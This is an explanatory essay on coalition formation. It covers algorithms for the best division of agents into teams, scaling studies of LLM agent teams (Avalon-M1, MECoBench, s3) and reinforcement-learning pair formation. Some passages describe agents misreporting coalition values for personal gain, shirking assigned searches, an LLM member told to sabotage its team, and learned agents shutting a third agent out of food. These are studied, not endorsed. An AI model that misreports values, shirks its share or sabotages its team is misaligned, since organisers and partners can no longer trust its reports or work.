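With majority consent, no arrangement of eight or more firms is stable. Six members of the full alliance can outvote the other two and drop them. Five of those six can then drop the sixth, which raises their payoffs from 56 to 57.

Majority rule works better for teams that help outsiders, because usually only a few agents want to break away from them. In the public-good example, one agent wants to leave the full team for a payoff of 16, but the other two would fall from 12 to 7 and vote against it. In the alliance, the majority wants to break up the team.

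The running example resembles the alliance because three of the four agents gain by leaving the full team under equal sharing. If all four have already signed, a unanimity rule keeps them together and preserves the extra 6. But three agents who foresee the rule would rather start as a trio, so the rule does not get all four to sign.

Unanimity also makes it harder to deal with free riders. A majority could expel free riders in Charness and Yang's experiment, but under unanimity a free rider could veto its own expulsion. A contract could make an exception to unanimity for members who do not contribute, but only if the others can prove that they did not.

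## Computing the best division into teams

Agents who bargain for themselves may settle on a division that wastes value. To measure the waste or propose a better division, an organiser has to know which division produces the most value. Computer scientists call the problem of finding it coalition structure generation. The input is the value of every coalition, and the solution is the coalition structure, or division into teams, with the highest total value. Delivery companies face this problem when they share trucks, as do rescue services when they sort hundreds of people into teams after a disaster.

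In a superadditive game the grand coalition is the best division, so there is nothing to compute. In other games, merging can reduce total value. Among the reasons, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, mention communication, antitrust penalties and the difficulty of planning for a large team in limited time. Free riding is another reason. In the earlier example, where working costs 6 and the fourth member of the full team idles, teams of one, two, three and four keep 4, 18, 42 and 42, so the best division is a trio and a lone agent, with a total of 46.

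Checking every division works only for small groups. There are 15 divisions for four agents, 115,975 for ten and more than 5 × 10¹³ for twenty. To count them, let Z(n, k) be the number of ways to split n agents into k teams. The last agent either joins one of k existing teams or forms its own, so

Z(n, k) = k · Z(n − 1, k) + Z(n − 1, k − 1).

A computer that checked a billion divisions a second would need 14 hours for twenty agents and about 147 years for twenty-five.

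### A guarantee from a partial search

Sandholm and his co-authors proved that a search can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best by checking only the grand coalition and every split into two teams, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions for n agents. If no coalition has a negative value, the best division overall is worth at most n times the best of these.

Every coalition appears in one of these divisions, either as the full team or as one side of a split, so the best of these divisions is worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition. The best division overall has at most n teams, each worth no more than that coalition, so it is worth at most n times what the search finds. This search cannot guarantee a smaller factor. If each agent produces 1 alone and larger teams produce nothing, the best division is worth n, but the search finds a division worth only 1.

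No other search of this size or smaller gives any guarantee, because a coalition that the search leaves out could be worth arbitrarily more than all the others. A search that skips the split into P and Q must examine two other divisions to cover both coalitions, since no other division contains both.

In the running example, with everyone working, the search checks eight divisions: the full team (76), four ways to form a trio and a lone agent (70), and three ways to form two pairs (60). These checks guarantee only that no division is worth more than 4 × 76 = 304. Also checking the division in which everyone works alone (40) halves the limit to 152. The six remaining divisions each have one pair and two lone agents and produce 50, so the full team is best.

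One extra check halves the limit for any number of agents, but later improvements require many more checks. The theorem gives these figures for ten agents.

| Divisions checked | Number | Share of all divisions | The best is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team and all splits into two | 512 | 0.44% | 10 times the best found |
| The same and everyone alone | 513 | 0.44% | 5 times |
| The same and all with 8 or 9 teams | 1,308 | 1.1% | 3 times |
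| The same and all with 6 or 7 teams | 30,015 | 26% | 2 times |
| All of them | 115,975 | 100% | The best found |

The order of the search also matters for negotiations. If agents start alone and consider mergers, as seems natural, they have no guarantee about the quality of the best division found until the very end, because the full team comes last. Sandholm and colleagues recommend starting from the full team, considering every way to split it in two, and then looking at everyone alone and at mergers from there.

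### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming finds the best division for certain. It works out the best way to divide each small coalition, stores the answer, and reuses it for larger ones. Let f(C) be the highest total that the members of C can produce, either as one team or split up. For a single agent, f(C) = v(C). For a larger coalition,

f(C) = max{ v(C), max [f(C′) + f(C″)] }

where the inner maximum runs over all ways to split C into two parts, C′ and C″. Only splits into two are necessary, because f(C′) and f(C″) already allow for further splits.

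In the running example with an idle fourth member, the calculation goes as follows.

| Team size | Value as one team | Best split into two | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 42 | 4 + 18 = 22 | 42 |
| 4 | 42 | 4 + 42 = 46 | 46 |

The algorithm also records the best choice at each step. When we read these records from the bottom up, the four agents split into a trio and a lone agent, and the trio is not split further.

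When agents differ, the table needs a row for every coalition, and the number of steps grows like 3ⁿ because each agent can be in the first part of a split, in the second part, or outside the coalition. Four agents need 25 comparisons. Twenty agents need about 1.7 billion, while there are more than 50 trillion ways to divide them into teams. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) points out that the method needs a lot of memory and produces no usable answer until it finishes.

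Many of the comparisons are redundant. With four agents, the algorithm can skip the 12 comparisons, out of 25, that split a trio. Those splits lead to a pair and two lone agents, which the algorithm can also reach by splitting the full team into two pairs and then splitting one pair. An improved version called IDP uses this idea and splits only the full team and coalitions of up to two-thirds of the agents.

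### Searching by team size

Another method groups the divisions by the sizes of their teams. Four agents have five possible patterns of team sizes: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Ten agents have 42 patterns and twenty have 627, so a computer can easily list them all.

The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the value of the best division in each pattern without examining any of the divisions. The upper limit is the sum of the highest coalition values for each size in the pattern. The lower limit is the sum of the average coalition values for those sizes. Elkind and colleagues prove that this sum equals the average value of all the divisions in the pattern, and the best division is at least as good as the average.

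Suppose four agents of different abilities each produce 10 alone. Pairs produce 30 on average and 36 at most, trios produce 60 on average and 64 at most, and the full team produces 70.

| Pattern | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 70 |
| 3+1 | 70 | 74 |
| 2+2 | 60 | 72 |
| 2+1+1 | 50 | 56 |
| 1+1+1+1 | 40 | 40 |

The algorithm drops the last two patterns because their upper limits are below 70. It then searches 3+1, the pattern with the highest upper limit, and finds that the best division into a trio and a single agent is worth 74. This exceeds 72, the most that two pairs could produce, so the search ends after four divisions.

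If the search stops early, the limits also show how far the current answer could be from the best one. For example, if the current division is worth 70 and the highest upper limit is 74, the best division is worth at most 4 more. In the worst case, though, the limits rule out nothing and the algorithm has to look at nearly every division, which takes much longer than dynamic programming.

### Combining the two methods

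Hybrid algorithms combine the speed of searching with limits and the worst-case protection of dynamic programming. Elkind and her co-authors describe a version that runs dynamic programming first, but only up to some team size. With four agents, for example, it might work out whether each pair does better together or apart. Searching the 2+2 divisions with the better value for each pair then also covers 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1, so those two patterns need no separate search. ODP-IP (2016) and BOSS (2021) are hybrids of this kind.

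Their worst case still depends on the dynamic programming half. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) improves that half by choosing more carefully which coalition sizes to split. With ten agents, splitting only the coalitions of 2, 4, 6 and 10 members reaches 39 of the 42 patterns of coalition sizes. A second process that splits those of 2, 8 and 10 reaches the other three, such as 7+2+1. These sets need to be computed only once for each number of agents. The resulting algorithm, SMART, was faster than ODP-IP and BOSS on every type of problem tested.

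The newest algorithm, SEFAR, comes from many of the same researchers (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026, *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*). A preparatory program chooses the sets of sizes and the number of parallel processes, and SEFAR adds upper limits to discard patterns during the search. The researchers tested it with 15 to 22 agents. The table compares its run time in seconds, without the upper limits, with the run times of IDP and of ODP, a version of dynamic programming that makes still fewer comparisons.

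| Agents | SEFAR | IDP | ODP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| 18 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 19.8 |

Part of this gain may come from running several processes at once. With the upper limits switched on, SEFAR was at least as fast as ODP-IP and BOSS on most of nine types of problem, with 50 random instances of each. ODP-IP was fastest on one type and nearly tied with SEFAR on another. The comparison leaves out SMART, which had already beaten ODP-IP and BOSS, so it is unclear whether SEFAR is the fastest exact method.

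The problem types differ in how the researchers generate the coalition values. *A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2016) defines the uniform type as one in which a coalition's value is its size times a random number between 0 and 1. Each coalition gets its own random number, so a trio can have a high value even if every pair within it has a low one. Real teams are probably more regular than this, and I would not expect the rankings to carry over to them reliably.

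Better algorithms also don't change how fast the work grows. Each extra agent roughly triples the time for dynamic programming. If SEFAR's worst-case time keeps growing at that rate beyond 22 agents, it would take about 14 hours for 30 agents and almost a century for 40.

### Hundreds or thousands of agents

For larger groups, the practical choice is an algorithm that searches for a good division without guaranteeing the best one. In *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) put the limit of exact methods at 30 to 40 agents and propose an algorithm called SALDAE for groups of thousands.

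SALDAE starts from some division, such as the full team, and generates its neighbours by splitting one team or merging two. It moves to the most valuable neighbour and repeats. Whenever it finds a new best division, it also checks the divisions on a path between the old best and the new one, because a mixture of two good divisions may be better than either. It keeps a list of less promising divisions to return to when it gets stuck. Several searches run in parallel from different starting points, and a rule stops them from examining the same division twice.

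SALDAE was tested on problems with 4 to 20 agents, where ODP-IP could find the true optimum, and was given no more time than ODP-IP needed. With exponentially distributed values, SALDAE found the best division in 91% of cases. Two earlier algorithms for large groups did much worse, with PICS finding it in 7% of cases and CSG-UCT in 5%.

With hundreds or thousands of agents, nobody knows the best division, so the researchers compared how much each algorithm improved on everyone working alone. SALDAE did best in most tests and tied with PICS on two types of problem. These results rank the algorithms but don't show how far SALDAE's divisions are from the best ones. By the 1999 theorem, guaranteeing a limit on that gap for a hundred agents with arbitrary values would require checking about 6 × 10²⁹ divisions.

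### A claim of polynomial time

Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, claims that simple greedy methods can get close to the best division in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only like a fixed power of the number of agents. Dynamic programming and integer programming, by contrast, would need exponential time to do as well. The claim depends on a random model of coalition values,

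v(S) = Σ wⱼ · [Tⱼ ⊆ S] + ξ(S).

Here T₁, T₂ and so on are special groups with no members in common. The bracket is 1 if S includes every member of Tⱼ and 0 otherwise, so S earns the bonus wⱼ only for a complete group. The last term is random noise, drawn separately for each coalition.

The greedy method picks teams from a list of candidates, and the theorem assumes that the special groups are already on that list. The model does not include the hard part, which would be finding these groups among 2ⁿ coalitions.

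The model also makes the problem easy for any method, because its values are superadditive apart from the noise. The full team contains all the special groups and collects every bonus, so it is the best division. An organiser could propose it without any search, and the slow methods could also begin by checking it.

The proof also has a gap. It requires the noise of every coalition to stay below 2σ√ln(2n), where σ is the typical size of the noise. Any one coalition is very likely to stay below this limit, but there are 2ⁿ coalitions. With twenty agents and normally distributed noise, about 130 of the million coalitions would exceed it. A division made of coalitions with high noise may therefore be worth more than the special groups, and the proof does not show that the greedy result comes close to that division's value.

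Some real tasks resemble the model. An operation needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse, and other people in the building make no difference. But the model also assumes that adding an agent never makes a team less productive and that nobody belongs to two special groups. The second assumption fails for the reviewer who could work with either of two coders, and for the running example, in which any two agents produce 10 more together than apart.

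A follow-up, *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (Majumdar, 2026), drops the assumption that the organiser knows the coalitions' values. The organiser instead sees the total payoff of many past episodes and which candidate coalitions were active in each. If only K of m candidates matter, a number of episodes proportional to K log m is enough to identify them, and an exact algorithm can then work with that short list. The result requires that no two candidates were active in nearly the same episodes, so it would not apply to data from companies that always send out the same teams. With K = 5, the correlation between any two candidates must be below 1/9.

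### Shorter descriptions of the values

Even writing down the problem is hard, because thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions. Most practical problems, however, have some regularity that allows a shorter description.

If agents fall into a few types, a team's value depends only on how many agents of each type it has. With ten coders and ten reviewers, there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 values. If all agents are identical, one value per team size is enough, as in the running example.

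A synergy coalition group lists the value of each single agent and of only those larger coalitions that produce more than their members could in any split. In an example from Riley and colleagues, four agents produce 2, 1, 1 and 2 alone, and the first two produce 5 together. These five numbers replace the fifteen needed to list every coalition. The third and fourth agents together are worth 1 + 2 = 3, and the full team is worth 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. The list is no shorter for the running example, because every coalition there produces more than its parts and must be included.

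The list also makes it easier to check whether a division of the payoff is stable, because only listed coalitions need checking. If an unlisted coalition could gain by leaving, at least one of its listed parts could gain too. But finding the value of an unlisted coalition means finding its best split, which is the original problem again.

Marginal contribution nets use rules to describe the values of coalitions. Each rule lists some agents and adds an amount to the value of any coalition that includes them. A rule may also require that certain agents be absent. The running example takes eleven rules, which add 10 for each agent, add 10 for each pair, and subtract 24 if all four agents are present. Removing the last rule gives the convex variant, in which the full team produces 100.

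The best division can be hard to find even when the coalition values have a short description. Suppose each coalition on a list is worth 1 and all others are worth nothing. Finding the best division then means finding the largest number of listed coalitions that share no members. This problem is NP-complete, and Sandholm et al. use it to show that coalition structure generation is NP-complete too.

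### When agents have reasons to cheat

All these algorithms maximise the total and ignore what each agent receives. In the running example with everyone working, they return the full team, although its core is empty.

The algorithm of Riley and his co-authors narrows this gap. It records the synergy coalition group while searching for the best division, then uses that list to find the payoffs that make the gain per member from breaking away as small as possible. In the running example, these payoffs are again 19 each. If the best division has several teams, the method may require one team to pay another. Without such payments, the most valuable division is not always the most stable one.

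The agents may also supply the values themselves. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) studies how to divide the calculations among them. If every agent calculated the value of each coalition it belongs to, twenty agents would make about 10.5 million calculations instead of the one million needed to value each coalition once. Some earlier methods avoid this duplication but assign agents coalitions they do not belong to. An agent outside a coalition has no reason to calculate that coalition's value carefully, and may misreport it to prevent the coalition from forming.

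In Payne and Riley's method, each agent calculates only coalitions that include it, and no two agents calculate the same one. They do not need to exchange messages. If the agents sit in a circle, a pattern such as "two neighbours" produces a different pair each time it rotates by one seat, and each agent takes the pair that starts at its own seat. Patterns that repeat before a full turn, such as two agents on opposite sides, produce fewer coalitions than there are agents, and a fixed rule decides which agents calculate them. Four agents can divide their fifteen coalitions as 4, 4, 4 and 3.

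Members can still lie, as Payne and Riley acknowledge. In the running example, one agent calculates the value of the full team and of one of its trios. If it reports 69 instead of 76 for the full team and 61 instead of 60 for the trio, the division into that trio and a lone agent appears to be worth 71, more than any other. An organiser who trusts the reports forms that trio, and the liar gets 20 instead of 19.

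Sandholm and colleagues consider the case where everyone knows the values and the agents share the work of searching. An agent may skip its part to save effort, or hide a division in which it would earn little. Their scheme randomly assigns each agent a part of the search, and each reports the best division it found. The scheme then picks one agent at random to check another's part. If the checker finds a better division than the one reported, the agent that reported it pays the checker a penalty.

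No fixed plan is stable under this scheme, so the agents have to randomise. If agents always search honestly, checking is a waste of effort, but if nobody checks, there is less reason to search. Suppose that searching a part and checking it each cost 1, the penalty is 100, and a check always exposes skipped work. With four agents, in equilibrium each agent does its search 99% of the time and the chosen checker checks 4% of the time. A higher penalty makes agents search even more often and check even less, so enforcement takes very little effort.

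The scheme needs someone who can collect the penalty, and it assumes that the agents make no deals outside it. In the running example, the scheme gives the agents good reason to report that the full team produces the most, but three of them can still leave as a trio.

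## What AI agents gain from larger teams

Coalition theory takes the value v(S) of each coalition S as given. Researchers have begun to measure how the results of a team of AI agents change with its size. In most of these experiments the agents share one goal, so none has a reason to free ride. A larger team can still achieve less per member because its members get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

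In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope. The more people pulled together, the less force each added. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* fits curves to his data, and one of them estimates that eight people pulling together exert roughly half the force they would exert separately. This may be because people pull at slightly different moments, or because they try less hard when others are pulling too, which psychologists call social loafing. AI agents with a shared goal should have only the first problem, poor coordination. But teams of language models also suffer because their members tend to give the same answers.

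### Effective team size

Suppose N agents answer a question and take a vote. Each is right with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)/N, so a larger team gives a steadier result. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The team then carries as much evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents, which is its effective team size. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people who are likely to resemble each other.

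The scaling law, which dates from June 2026, allows the correlation to fall as the team grows. It sets ρ = cN^(−β), so the effective team size is

N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

| c and β | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
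| 0.85 and 0 (debate on multiple-choice questions) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.34 and 0.25 (agents revising alone on maths problems) | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.34 and 1 (hypothetical) | 2.4 | 7.7 | 22.6 |

For thirty debating agents, the calculation is 30/(1 + 0.85 × 29) = 30/25.65, or about 1.17. Adding more agents would raise this to 1.18 at most.

The researchers estimated c and β mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in teams of up to thirty copies. The tasks were 724 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, 1,017 maths word problems with numerical answers, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Every agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it received its team-mates' answers before revising. In one control it received only its own earlier answer, and in another it received answers to unrelated questions.

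With c and β estimated from teams of two, three and five, the formula's predictions for teams of seven to thirty were off by 5.5% on average, compared with 32% for a simple power law. A version that held the correlation constant was off by 8.3%, so most of the accuracy comes from the older survey formula.

However, these numbers measure how varied a team's answers are. Thirty agents who all give the same answer count as one, even if the answer is correct, so a team with a low effective size may still do excellent work. On the maths problems, debating teams had an effective size of about 1.8, while teams whose members revised alone reached about 6, yet the two did almost equally well. Accuracy was about 10% before revision and rose by 16 points with debate and 18 points without it. The gain came from revising, and seeing team-mates' answers added nothing. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as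 many prompt tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) per effective agent.

The researchers concluded that, among the set-ups they tested, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a ceiling of about 1.9 on the MMLU questions, up from 1.2, and of 2.9 on the maths problems, up from 1.8. A ceiling remained because β stayed near zero.

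There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, a higher effective team size need not mean better judgement. On GPQA, mixing models raised the ceiling on effective size from 1.2 to 1.8, but showing the agents irrelevant answers raised it to 1.9, because distraction also makes answers more varied. Second, the gain from mixing depends on how agreement is measured. On the MMLU questions, two agents from different model families agreed nearly as often as two from the same family. Calculated from this agreement, the effective size of a team of thirty mixed agents is still only about 1.2.

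Most of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest open one had 32 billion. The stronger models agreed even more. A small reasoning model that answered 87% of the MMLU questions correctly on its own had an effective team size of almost exactly 1, and its accuracy left a team little to correct. Results on short-answer questions are therefore weak evidence of what a team of strong models could do on work that takes days.

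### Teams against their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams of different models scored higher than their average member, but lower than they would have if a question counted as correct whenever at least one member got it right. Each team had four models of different strength, which talked for four rounds before a majority vote decided the team's answer. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five tests.

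| Test | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | The same, knowing the strongest member | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
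| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Discussion helped on every test, unlike the result for copies of one small model. But a team that was not told which member was strongest never beat the best single model. It came within two points on four of the tests, a gap too small to mean much with 100 questions, and was more than ten points behind on mathematics. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five tests, though users would rarely have that information.

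The last column is a demanding standard because it counts lucky guesses. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but no discussion could reveal which one. The gap between 76% and 88.8% on GPQA therefore overstates how much knowledge the team failed to use.

Researchers tested the effect of team size with three group exercises that psychologists designed for people. In one, the team ranks fifteen items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon, and one member has the experts' reasoning. The teams had two, four or eight agents and used the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In all three exercises, larger teams fell further behind their expert, even when everyone knew who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

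The transcripts suggest why. Members who lacked the information proposed a ranking halfway between their own and the expert's. In two of the exercises, teams scored worse the more often members did this. No agent gained from the worse ranking, so this is a failure to weigh evidence and not a conflict of interest. Averaging also protected the teams when the researchers told one member to sabotage them, because it diluted that member's bad advice.

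### One to five agents in a simulated home

Physical tasks add another difficulty, since agents can block each other or reach for the same object. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models that can process images do chores in a simulated apartment, such as finding objects and putting them where they belong. To test team size, they used one to five agents, who could all go anywhere, and gave every team 60 steps in total, so each member of a team of five had 12.

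As teams grew, success generally rose, levelled off and then fell. Most models did better with a second agent, although the InternVL3.5 models did worse. The best team size depended on the model and on how the team was organised. When one agent directed the others, a model with 32 billion parameters still gained from a third agent, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family did best in a pair. Having a leader worked well in small teams, but it stopped helping sooner than open discussion did as teams grew, probably because everything had to pass through one agent.

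Liu and colleagues found that cutting off communication hurt performance, especially in larger teams. The success rate was 12 points higher in cases where one agent asked another to do something specific, such as pick up an object, than in cases without such a request. It was about 2 points higher where agents merely divided up rooms or subtasks. These comparisons between cases do not prove that the requests caused the success.

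The fixed total makes this a fair test of effort, but it doesn't account for time. Five agents with 12 steps each can finish in a fifth of the time that one agent needs for 60, so a team larger than the peak size could still be the better choice for an owner who needs results quickly.

### Large teams at the frontier

Developers now run much larger teams on much longer tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 copies of its Claude model write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build the core of the Linux operating system. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor writing more than a million lines of code for a single project.

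These projects show that large teams can finish large jobs, but not how much a smaller team would have achieved. Anthropic gives one direct comparison in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the best set-up with a single agent scored 83.73% and one with several agents scored 86.57%, which is about a sixth fewer errors.

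The system card for the later Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of one to a hundred agents on tasks that last 24 hours. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that scores kept rising with the number of agents, but by less and less. When the task was to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the team of a hundred organised itself, and about a dozen agents became deputies between the leader and the rest. The same model formed no such layer on a task about a knowledge base.

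The largest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, it was an open question whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Converting the proof into a form that a computer checked took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives said the cost was in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

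A much smaller team of nearly 100 agents had first solved a similar problem in about 50 hours. It involved the Euler equations, in which the fluid has no viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from other problems. Its researchers assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, and later passed each group's most useful ideas to the others. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model during the work.

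The agents working on Navier–Stokes together wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so most of their work was private. A single agent writing 50 tokens per second would need more than 80 years to write as much, though it might need fewer tokens, since groups that try different approaches in parallel produce a lot that nobody uses. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried a single agent on the problem. The proof therefore does not show how much the number of agents contributed, compared with the new model or the researchers' guidance.

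### The same compute without a team

A team may do better than one agent simply because it uses more computing power. Zarov and colleagues tested this with Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model they trained to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files and a message board, and the training rewarded all of them for the team's result.

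The researchers compared the largest team with two alternatives. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole team. In the other, eight agents attempted the task without communicating, and another copy of the model picked the best attempt.

| Task | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as the team with 8 | Best pick of eight separate attempts |
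|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
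| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Most of the full team's apparent synergy came from extra computing. On the eleven tests where the team beat the single agent, the agent with extra tokens achieved about four-fifths of that gain. Across all fourteen tests, the team beat the one chosen from eight separate attempts by less than a point on average.

The team's advantage is speed. The researchers estimate, assuming every agent writes 50 tokens per second, that the team took a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens and just over half as long as the separate attempts. By this estimate, an olympiad proof took 48 minutes instead of 132. The speedup is limited because some steps have to wait for others. Between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens lay on its longest chain of dependent steps, so it could be at most two to four times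 as fast as one agent writing the same tokens in sequence.

A team also needs time to get started. On a set of open-ended research and engineering tasks that ran for up to 12 hours, the single agent led for about the first 0.4 hours, while the teams were still hiring and planning. Teams of up to two and up to four hires then overtook it, finishing with average scores of 19.2% and 19.8% against its 18.5%. The team of up to eight hires finished at 18.1%.

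Training seems to matter a good deal. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as a team of up to eight hires than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and by several points on average. They may have been able to cooperate but lacked practice with the team's tools. A group's value can therefore depend on what its members have learnt, which v(S) treats as fixed.

### Which tasks split well

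*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks in which agents must combine what they know from tasks in which any agent could succeed alone. Suppose each of N agents holds one piece of information and one of them needs all the pieces. If each transfer to that agent succeeds independently with probability q, it gets every piece with probability q^(N−1). With q = 0.9, this is 73% for four agents and 21% for sixteen. Sixteen agents would need q to be about 0.98 to reach 73%.

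Suppose each agent searches independently and finds the answer with probability p. At least one of N agents then finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, this is 34% for four agents and 81% for sixteen. A larger team therefore does better even without cooperation, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. To show a gain from cooperation, a team has to beat the success rate of the same number of agents searching independently, which rises with team size.

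Jha and colleagues trained very small models, in teams of four with a shared reward, to decide when to send and read messages. In one task, each agent held a number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. Teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative. In the other task, each agent searched its own copy of a branching maze for the exit. Communication cut repeated searching by almost half, and the teams solved up to 9.4 percentage points more mazes than agents trained and run separately on the same budget. The maze comparison is cleaner evidence of synergy than the results for Avalon-M1-Mini because it also matches the amount of training, but both tasks are far simpler than paid work.

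The same division explains much of the table. The team did better than separate attempts on professional work and research reports, which consist of parts that different agents can handle and someone has to put together. Eight separate searches did better than a team on obscure facts, because such facts are hard to find but easy to recognise. Software is harder to share, because agents change the same files and each change can break another agent's work. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI's documentation recommends extra agents for jobs that split into independent parts and advises against them where agents must often edit the same material. The compiler project ran into this limit when its 16 agents all got stuck on the same bug.

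In the running example, a team of three produces twice as much per head as a lone agent, but none of these results shows such a gain. The largest gain from a small team in the table is on the olympiad proofs, where three agents together scored less than twice as much as one. So value per head falls with team size when one agent can do the job at all. It can rise only when a lone agent would achieve almost nothing, for example because each agent holds a number that the others need.

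An owner with many separate jobs would usually do better to give each agent its own job. On most tests, the team with up to eight hires wrote four to eight times as many tokens as one agent. Even four times the tokens, used on separate JobBench tasks, would earn about 86 points in total, while the team earned 37 on a single task. The large team makes sense when one job is worth far more than any other, or when the result is needed soon. The Navier–Stokes problem met the first condition, and OpenAI may have believed that it met the second, having heard rumours that others had solved it.

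## AI agents that choose partners and share rewards

The AI teams described so far worked towards one goal for one owner. Agents with separate rewards also have to decide whom to work with, and each may gain by letting a partner down. Researchers first studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats more often those that bring more reward.

### Learning to pair up

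In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), five learning agents play a game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, every agent either picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 and the agent it picked gets 1. The highest possible total is 8, when two pairs form and the fifth agent sits out.

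Agents that learned only from their own reward formed no teams and earned nothing. The payoffs may explain why. If the other agent picks you with probability p, picking it gives an average reward of 4p − 2 (2 if it picks you, −2 if it doesn't), while sitting out gives an average of p (1 if it picks you, 0 if it doesn't). Picking is better only if p is above two-thirds. At the start of training, when agents act almost at random, p is about one-fifth, so they learn to stop picking anyone before any pair has settled.

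A pair can also break up. If A leaves B for C while B still picks A, A gets 3 instead of 2, C gets 2 instead of nothing, and B loses 2.

Baker changed how the agents were trained but kept the game the same. Each training episode randomly divided the agents into groups and gave each agent a random mix of its own reward and the rewards of others in its group. Agents saw only noisy versions of these mixes, and some agents' versions were more accurate than others'. An agent that could not tell whether another was on its side had to judge by the other's behavior. For the test, Baker turned off all reward sharing and told the agents so.

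Agents trained in this way formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the game. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, they cooperated with each other but defected against a program that always defected. Greater uncertainty during training made the pairs more stable and led to cooperation sooner.

In a harder game, three simulated agents needed food, but there was only enough for two. With the new training, average reward rose and deaths fell. Up to 90% of the deaths fell on a single agent, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it from the food. The training was slow, taking about 3.8 million episodes for every 1,000 steps of learning, and agents that Baker had assigned to a fixed pair still did better.

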